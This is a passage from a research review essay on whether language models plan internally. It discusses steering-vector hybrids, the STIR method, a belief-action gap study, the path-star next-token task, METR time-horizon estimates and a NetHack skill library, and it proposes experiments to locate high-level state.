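Here $p_b$ and $p_r$ are the base and reasoning models' probabilities for each possible next token $y$. Two identical models would still get a high score wherever both spread their probability over many tokens.

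Their intervention is more convincing. Wherever disagreement was high, they let the reasoning model write a single token and then had the base model continue. With about 8% of its tokens written this way, the small model recovered most of the larger model's reasoning performance and beat the reasoning version of Qwen3-0.6B. A few choices can evidently redirect a whole solution. But in a 1,000-token answer, 8% is 80 tokens from a model with about 13 times as many parameters, and those tokens may supply knowledge the small model lacks as well as steer the solution. As with patching, the changed words alone can explain the later effect, so this isn't evidence of a lasting plan in the activations.

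### Switching on reasoning steps in a base model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied activations rather than words. They wanted to know whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new reasoning skills or teaches it when to use skills it already has.

The researchers first needed a list of those skills, such as checking an intermediate result, backtracking or setting a subgoal. They collected about 430,000 sentences from reasoning models' answers to exam questions and averaged the activations over each sentence. Then they trained sparse autoencoders with only 5 to 50 features, far fewer than usual, so that each feature worked like a category of sentence. Another language model named the categories from examples. Between 10 and 20 categories described the sentences reasonably well.

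For each category, they trained a steering vector for the base model. They gave the base model the text that came before one of the reasoning model's sentences in that category, and adjusted the vector until adding it made that sentence more likely. The vectors are shared across problems, so the "checking" vector has to work for many different calculations.

They then combined the two models into a hybrid. The base model, whose weights stay fixed, writes the solution while the reasoning model processes the same text. A classifier uses the reasoning model's activations to pick the category of step that should come next, and the program adds the corresponding vector to the base model's activations. The program adds the vector only at some tokens, and a small extra network sets its strength.

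The table shows the share of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models that the hybrid recovered, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems. Distillation means training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions.

| How the reasoning model was trained | Number of models | Average share of the gap closed | Share of tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 76% | 5–12% |
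| Distillation | 4 | 8% | 12–24% |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 1 | 20% | 22–29% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use existing skills, while distillation changes the skills themselves. They acknowledge that the low scores for distilled models might instead mean that their method failed to find good vectors.

They also tested each part of the hybrid on a small and a large model trained by reinforcement learning. The full method closed about 77% of the gap in both, but choosing categories at random reduced this to 20–28%. Replacing the learned vectors with random ones of the same size made the hybrid worse than the base model, so the vectors' direction matters. Steering at random positions also made the small model worse, but it closed 28% of the gap in the large one. Some of the large model's gain therefore comes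 from pushing it towards reasoning-like text, even at random positions.

### How much the hybrid proves

The hybrid's gain over the base model depends partly on the base model's score, which changed a lot between versions of the paper. An earlier version reported a score of 92.6% for Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the later version, the same base model scored about 69.5%, and the hybrid raised this to 95.5%. Compared with the earlier score, the gain would be only about three points. Prompting, grading and length limits can all affect such scores, so some of the gain may come from getting the base model to present and finish its answers properly. The hybrid also raised the score on the harder MATH500 problems, from 61.1% to 81.8%, but there is no comparable earlier score here to check this against.

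The earlier version also supported a broader claim. Its hybrid closed 56% of the gap on GSM8K for a distilled Llama model. In the later version, the hybrid for the same pair did slightly worse than the base model. The newer distinction between reinforcement learning and distillation fits the newer data, but it rests on few models and has changed between versions.

Another concern is that the reasoning model might pass the base model information about the answer. The researchers argue that this is implausible because they steer so few tokens, but even those few could carry enough information. A choice among 15 categories can carry almost four bits, so 50 choices could carry nearly 200, while a whole number below 10,000 needs only about 13. The use of the same few vectors for every problem is more reassuring, since a vector for checking or backtracking has no obvious way to encode a particular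 number.

The reasoning model also chooses all the steps. The experiment is good evidence that these base models can carry out many of the right steps when something else selects them, but it doesn't show where or how a reasoning model selects them.

### Different directions at different moments

*Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions* argues against fixed steering vectors, using the example of a vector that discourages checking. Such a vector may keep a model from repeating itself early in a solution but later prevent it from catching a real mistake.

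The researchers built a method called STIR that chooses a new direction at each paragraph break. To make a library of directions, they had a model attempt each training problem several times and scored the attempts for being correct and short. At each break $m$, they averaged the activations of the better attempts and subtracted the average of the worse ones:

$$v_m = \mu_m^{+} - \mu_m^{-}$$

The library stores each direction $v_m$ with $\mu_m^{-}$, the state it is meant to correct. It also stores the successful states $\mu_m^{+}$ with an instruction to do nothing, so that the method can leave a good solution unchanged. A selection step then keeps directions that worked well and differ from one another.

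At each paragraph break while the model solves a new problem, STIR looks up stored states similar to the current one. It tries the best candidates for a few tokens and measures whether they make the model more confident in what it writes. It then applies the most promising direction, or none if all the scores are too low.

The researchers tested STIR on six benchmarks, four in mathematics and two in general knowledge. STIR raised the average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 70.9% to 77.7%, compared with 72.7% for SEAL, an existing method that uses a fixed steering vector. The answers were also 11% shorter. STIR beat SEAL on average in all four models, and SEAL did worse than no steering in two of them.

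The largest gain, from 45.9% to 53.4% in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, is less impressive than it looks because more than half of it may come from only five extra correct answers on the two AIME tests. All the AIME scores are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 problems per test. So few answers would have such a large effect because the average weights each benchmark equally. A stronger push shortened answers further, but three of the four models were then less accurate than without steering.

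The comparison with SEAL doesn't isolate the benefit of changing direction over time, because STIR also gets its directions differently and tests them before using them. Without this testing, the 7B model's accuracy fell to 83.3% on the AMC 2023 competition and 81.0% on MATH500, both lower than with no steering, so similarity to a stored state was not enough to pick a useful direction. A fairer comparison would use the same library and the same testing step, but keep the first chosen direction for the whole answer. If changing direction matters, this version should do clearly worse.

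### A choice of skill and a policy over options

In Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid, the reasoning model selects when to use a skill, such as "check this result" or "try another approach", and the base model turns that choice into words suited to the problem. The reasoning model therefore acts loosely like the higher-level policy $\mu$ in the options framework, which chooses among options.

The formal definition of an option is too easy to satisfy, since an option may last only one step. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual description of a language model in reinforcement learning, in which the state is the prompt and the text so far, and each action is a single token. Under this description, every language model is trivially a policy over one-step options. HICRA gives some tokens more credit, but the model still chooses one token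 at a time. Internal RL, by contrast, learns to choose codes that each last for many steps. Wang and colleagues, who introduced HICRA, suggest moving from tokens to larger units of strategy in future work.

A more demanding version would require the chosen skill to last until its job is done. In the hybrid, the classifier makes a new choice at each token, so a check may continue for a sentence either because an earlier choice to check is still in effect or because the sentence so far already reads like the start of a check. STIR chooses less often, but the researchers decided that it would choose at paragraph breaks. Neither method shows that a model's own state keeps a skill active or ends it at a meaningful boundary, so the tests for persistence and endings remain unmet.

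Two other tests have better support. Researchers can decode the type of reasoning step from the activations, although activations averaged over a whole sentence also contain much information about its wording. Steering along the directions for these steps changes behaviour in base models, at least for the models trained by reinforcement learning.

Whether models can combine these skills in sequences that were missing from training remains an open question. The hybrid can use the same skills on new problems, and STIR's library often helped on benchmarks it hadn't come from. But the hybrid follows whatever order the reasoning model selects, and neither experiment systematically used missing sequences. Researchers could identify such sequences in the grid, which had only 16 tasks, but they can't easily search all of a model's pretraining text. They could instead train a small model on solutions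 that never go straight from backtracking to checking, then switch on the two skills in that order.

Persistence is easier to test in existing models, using the kind of inserted remark proposed for the animal-list experiment. An experimenter could add the "checking" vector at the first token of a sentence, stop steering, insert the remark and see whether the model still checks more often than in runs with no steering. Varying the length of the remark would show how long the choice lasts. Inserting another neutral remark after the model finishes the check would show whether the choice ends there or leads to a second, unnecessary check.

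## Whether internal structure explains success on long tasks

Language-model agents, which are models that act repeatedly through tools such as a code editor, now complete software tasks that take people many hours. Internal structure that directs the work could explain this success, but so could a plan kept in the text the agent writes or in the program that runs it. Long tasks can also become feasible simply because a model makes fewer mistakes per step.

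### What a time horizon measures

The best-known figures come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR runs each agent on more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve of roughly this form:

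$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the horizon, and $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In early 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test suite has few very long tasks and that the times humans need for them are often guesses. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

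METR published new results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn in their title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Progress still looked exponential on work that can be checked automatically. The models were weaker on work that needs judgement, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the claim that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of about one human working week, with the length doubling every 3.6 months. That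 figure is third-hand, so less reliable than the earlier ones.

METR says that the horizon measures a task's difficulty, so a horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean that an agent follows a plan for 12 hours. It also says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions and often write code in one go. A task that takes an engineer a day may therefore require fairly few decisions from the agent. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

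Still, METR tries to exclude work that only looks long. It would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent that succeeds at such tasks must keep track of its progress somewhere.

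### Plans kept in text and software

METR tests each model inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools, runs its commands and returns the results. In such a scaffold, an agent that has to speed up a slow website might first write a list of steps: measure the loading time, find the slowest query, rewrite it, and measure again. After each step, it reads the list, ticks off the step and starts the next one.

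The list does much of what a manager would do. It lasts for the whole task, each item ends when its job is done, and the agent can reorder the items. These properties satisfy the last three of the five tests, but they belong to the file rather than the model. The model only has to turn the current item into suitable commands, much as the grid network turned an instruction from a labelled controller into a walk to a coloured cell.

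Written reasoning can do the same within a single answer, because a model that has written out its plan doesn't have to derive it again at later tokens. Notes in a file also help on very long tasks, because they survive when the scaffold deletes or summarises old text to make room.

Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent advance probably comes from code interpreters, verification and other surrounding software, and less from larger models. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Neither explanation requires a latent manager, but a model with better internal plans might also recover from mistakes more easily, so a latent manager isn't ruled out. Researchers have to change the text and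 the activations separately to find out where a decision is stored.

### The belief-action gap

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed both in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, play a simple game on a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text characters. The model must pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, it is shown the whole grid and whether it has the key, writes out its reasoning, and chooses left, right, up or down.

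The researchers wanted to know whether bad moves come from misreading the grid or from failing to act on a correct reading. They used probes to estimate where the model "believes" the agent is, and fitted a value $g$ to each state from the moves the model had chosen. The belief-action gap is the expected value that the chosen move $a$ loses compared with the best single move:

$$R = \max_{a'} E[g(s_{a'})] - E[g(s_a)]$$

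where $s_a$ is the state that move $a$ leads to, and the average runs over the positions the probe considers possible. In their made-up example, moving right has an expected value of 2.47 and moving up has 3.95. An agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48.

The average gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, even though the probes became worse at locating the agent. Their accuracy in identifying its exact position on unseen states fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning strengthens the link from information to action without improving the information itself. However, the size of the change in the gap is hard to interpret because they fitted separate values before and after reasoning, and those from before reasoning predicted only 29.2% of held-out moves, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves.

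They also tracked how the choice formed by interrupting the model at up to 80 points in each piece of reasoning, making it answer at once, and recording the probability of each move. The move it eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through, with a median of 524 tokens left. When the model explicitly committed to a move in the text, its preference had almost always settled before then.

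The model often favours a move well before it writes its conclusion, and continues to for hundreds of tokens. This looks like persistence, but the model may be working out the same answer again from the same text each time the researchers interrupt it.

### Reading a decision without controlling it

Next, Okcu and colleagues used a nonlinear readout of the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens before each forced answer to predict how decided the model was, meaning how concentrated its probability was on one move. The predictions had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.771 with the actual values, where 1 means identical ordering. A baseline that used only the length of the reasoning reached 0.644, so much of what the readout predicts could come from models usually being more decided after longer reasoning.

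Changing these activations seldom changed the move as intended:

| Change | How often the model switched to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with that move | 3.6% |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Replace a small part of the state with that from another decision | 0% |
| Replace the whole 12-token state, at the best layer tested | 20.8% |

Changing the text worked much better. When the researchers combined the grid from one decision with the reasoning from another, the model gave an average probability of about 0.6 to 0.67 to the move that matched the reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that matched the grid. Adding a single sentence claiming that the model's second-choice move was correct usually made the model switch to that move. It did so in 62.5% of the cases where the model had been over 95% confident in another move. Adding a neutral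 sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time.

Okcu and colleagues say their results don't show that the model leaves the decoded information unused, so it would be premature to conclude that the plan is in the text and the activations merely reflect it. They point out in an appendix that no steering direction is known to work on this model, so they had no positive control, meaning an intervention that should succeed if the method is sound. Without one, a failure to steer may come from a poorly chosen direction or strength.

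The comparison has two other weaknesses. The readout predicts how decided the model is, while the interventions were meant to change which move it picks, and a state could contain information about how decided the model is without containing the move. The 12-token replacement also left the rest of the reasoning in place, often more than a thousand tokens, so attention could still retrieve the original choice. Hanna and Ameisen's swap at the end of a story prompt had the same limitation.

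The game also provides little evidence about plans that span several moves. At every step, the model received the current grid but none of its earlier reasoning or moves, so it had to work out a plan such as "fetch the key first" again each time. A version that kept the earlier reasoning in some runs and removed it in others would be closer to a long task.

### When next-token training discourages looking ahead

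*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that next-token training can keep a model from learning to plan at all. It uses a path-star graph, in which several arms lead out from a central start node. The prompt lists the connections in random order and names the start and a goal at the end of one arm. The model has to write the path between them.

In a graph with start node 5 and three arms (5-2-9-4, 5-8-1-6 and 5-3-7-0), the correct path to goal node 6 is 5, 8, 1, 6. During training, the model predicts each token from the true tokens before it, which is called teacher forcing.

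| Token to predict | True path so far | What the prediction requires |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | Tracing back from 6 to 1, and from 1 to 8 |
| 1 | 5, 8 | Finding the connection that leads on from 8 |
| 6 | 5, 8, 1 | Finding the connection that leads on from 1 |

Only the first prediction requires looking ahead. In training, the model is then given the correct first node, which identifies the arm, so it can get the other two predictions right by following a single connection each time. A model that guesses the first node and then follows connections predicts 78% of the tokens correctly in training, but it finds the whole path only a third of the time when it has to generate every node.

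The remaining error should push the model to learn the first prediction, but it doesn't fall when the model learns only part of the solution. Knowing that 1 comes before 6 doesn't help the model pick 8 until it can also take the second step back, from 1 to 8. If the model had to predict 1 without having seen 8, learning a single step back would reduce its error, and it could build on that. Teacher forcing removes this intermediate task by supplying the 8.

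Bachmann and Nagarajan found that transformers and Mamba, a state-space model, picked the right arm about as often as they would by chance. The models learned the task when they had to write the path backwards from the goal, because each token is then one connection away from the one before it. In some cases they also learned it when training hid the true path and made them predict all its tokens from the prompt.

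Wu and colleagues' account of pre-caching helps explain the failure. Next-token training rewards early computation if later predictions depend on it, but here the later predictions are easy without it. The weakness is specific to choices whose consequences are obvious once the first token is known. In ordinary writing, a choice of topic or argument usually affects many tokens that are hard to predict from the previous token alone.

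Later work has narrowed the claim. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) found variants that models could learn with teacher forcing, for instance when training included the same graph with different goals. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) showed several ways for standard left-to-right models to solve the task and attributed the failure to too much easy supervision. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu et al., 2024) solved the task with a model that also learns to predict the previous token from the text that follows. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically* (Noroozizadeh et al., 2025) found that models could pick the correct arm of a large path-star graph when they had memorised the graph in their weights rather than reading it from the prompt.

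The path-finding models of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues are another counterexample, since they learned to solve most of the shorter graphs through ordinary next-token training alone. Next-token training can therefore produce models that look ahead, but a low loss doesn't guarantee that a model does. Frontier agents have also had reinforcement learning and other training, so we can't infer from the path-star result whether they plan.

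### How errors add up

In the path-star task, one wrong choice at the start ruins an answer in which every later step is correct. Long tasks also fail in the opposite way, when a sound plan breaks down because of a slip in carrying it out. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and never recovers from an error, it completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. The number of steps it can complete half the time is

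$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693. A test of single steps would barely distinguish the two models, even though one can handle tasks ten times as long.

Sinha and colleagues (2025) used this calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small improvements on short tasks can produce very large ones on long tasks. To test execution without requiring planning or outside knowledge, they also gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word and told them, turn by turn, which words to look up and add to a running total.

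Larger models kept going for many more turns, even when the smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single turn. Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, so the errors were not independent. To find out why, the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The models then made more new mistakes, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Using a larger model didn't remove this effect, but letting the model reason in writing before each answer largely did. With such reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in one turn.

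These results offer an explanation of longer horizons without a manager, because the researchers supplied the plan and models still varied enormously in how well they did. Self-conditioning also suggests that the text already in a model's context strongly influences what it does next. A model with an internal goal independent of that text might be less affected by a few planted errors, although keeping a running total is a poor test of a model's goals.

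Newer data show that slips alone can't account for the horizons. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If length were all that mattered and every run had a 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would succeed every time on only about one task in 64, assuming METR's usual six runs per task. Some tasks evidently require something the model can't do.

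Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A fixed error rate per minute of human work would not produce such a flat stretch.

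In OpenAI's own research work, agents also succeeded on long tasks more often than a constant error rate would predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. With a constant error rate, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so the rate on the longer tasks would have been 5% in March and 21% in October. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different tasks, and success also depends on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

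A model may fail a long task because it lacks a good plan, but it could equally lack a piece of knowledge or be unable to do one difficult step. Horizon data can't show which of these caused the failure.

### Skills supplied as code

If the hierarchy is built into the software, its effect on performance is much easier to measure. For *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) wrote a library of 78 skills for NetHack, the dungeon game that Matthews and colleagues also used. Each skill is a Python procedure such as "explore" or "fight in melee". Once the language model chooses a skill, the procedure issues individual game commands until it finishes, can't continue or encounters an emergency, such as losing health.

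Cupiał and colleagues define each skill as an option in the formal sense. The code contains the skill's policy and the rule for ending it, while the language model acts as the higher-level policy. The software also stores the map and the inventory, so the model, which gets only five turns of history and the two most recent observations, doesn't have to hold a state while a skill runs.

The researchers tested 14 models without further training. On average, models that chose only skills got 2.9 times as far as those that issued individual commands, by a measure based on human games, though progress rose only from 0.7% to 2.0% of the way to winning. Choosing skills also took about a fifth as many calls to the language model, which reduced the cost per game by 86%. Changing the software around an unchanged model thus had a large effect, which lends some support to Marcus's point about surrounding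 tools.

The advantage grew when the researchers trained two small models with reinforcement learning, using the change in game score as the reward. The average gain in dungeon depth was 7.2 times as large with skills as with individual commands, and 8.6 times as large with both. These ratios are large partly because the command-only models gained less than half a level. The models with skills also trained on more of the game per update, because each batch contained the same number of decisions and a skill can cover many game steps.

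When Llama-3.1-8B could use both skills and individual commands, training raised the median share of skills among its calls in a game from 41.1% to 77.7%. Cupiał and colleagues attribute the change mainly to a fall in invalid outputs, so it may not show that the model learned to work at a higher level. Across all games, the share of individual commands barely changed, from 33.3% of calls before training to 32.0% after.

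Those commands remained useful when the library lacked a needed skill. In one game, a guard demanded that GPT-5 drop its gold, which no skill could do. After several useless calls, GPT-5 dropped the gold with individual commands, followed the corridor out and went back to exploring with a skill.

This success can't be evidence that hierarchies emerge on their own, since people wrote the skills. It does show that a hierarchy can help with long tasks. Internal RL shows the same in toy worlds, using settings found inside a network. Neither result shows whether current language models get their results from a hierarchy of their own.

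### Removing the high-level state

The direct test is to remove the suspected high-level state and see whether the model then fails at long tasks but still succeeds at short ones. No one seems to have published such an experiment on a language model. Cupiał and colleagues ran a similar test on their software by removing one family of skills at a time. Performance fell most without exploration and navigation, and it generally fell less when the model could fall back on individual commands. The Sokoban study by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues comes closest to such a test inside a network. Erasing the components that store the planned path reduced the share of levels solved far more than erasing other components did.

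Researchers would first need a candidate structure, such as a set of directions in the residual stream from which a probe can decode an agent's current subgoal. They would then have the agent attempt tasks with one subgoal and tasks with many, while replacing the activation along those directions with its average over many tasks. This would remove the information about the subgoal while keeping the activations close to their usual range.

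A failure on long tasks alone would not be enough, because any damage to the model can have that effect. Suppose the intervention does nothing to planning and only makes the model slightly clumsier:

| Accuracy per step | 10-step task | 1,000-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9%, before the intervention | 99% | 37% |
| 99.7%, after the intervention | 97% | 5% |

Removing internal directions from a model can make it fail at long tasks but not short ones, even if the model never had a high-level controller. Removing random directions of the same size is a useful control, but it may do less general harm than removing directions the model uses.

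A better control compares two versions of a long task that require the same steps, so errors have the same chance to accumulate in both. In one version, the agent decides what to do next. In the other, the experimenter states the next subgoal each time the agent finishes one, as Sinha and colleagues did with their lists of words. If the removed state selects and tracks subgoals, removing it should severely impair performance on the first version but have little effect on the second. If removing it just makes the agent worse in general, performance would fall on both.

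The agent's notes need the same treatment. With its to-do list available, an agent might lose its internal subgoal and simply read it again. The researchers could therefore run the self-directed version with the state intact or removed, and with notes allowed or deleted:

| | Notes allowed | Notes deleted |
|---|---|---|
| State intact | The agent's normal performance | Succeeds if the internal state is enough |
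| State removed | Succeeds if the notes are enough | Should fail if the agent has no other record |

The first column matters most for existing agents, which can usually write notes. If removing the state makes little difference when the model has notes but ruins performance when it doesn't, the model has an internal plan that it doesn't need in normal use. An experiment that deletes the notes would also have to delete the written reasoning, since a model can state its next subgoal there too.

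Restoring the state should then restore performance, and inserting the state for a different subgoal should make the agent pursue that one. This would also provide the positive control that the grid experiment lacked. If the agent did equally well without the state, the result would be less informative, because a second copy of the subgoal might remain elsewhere.
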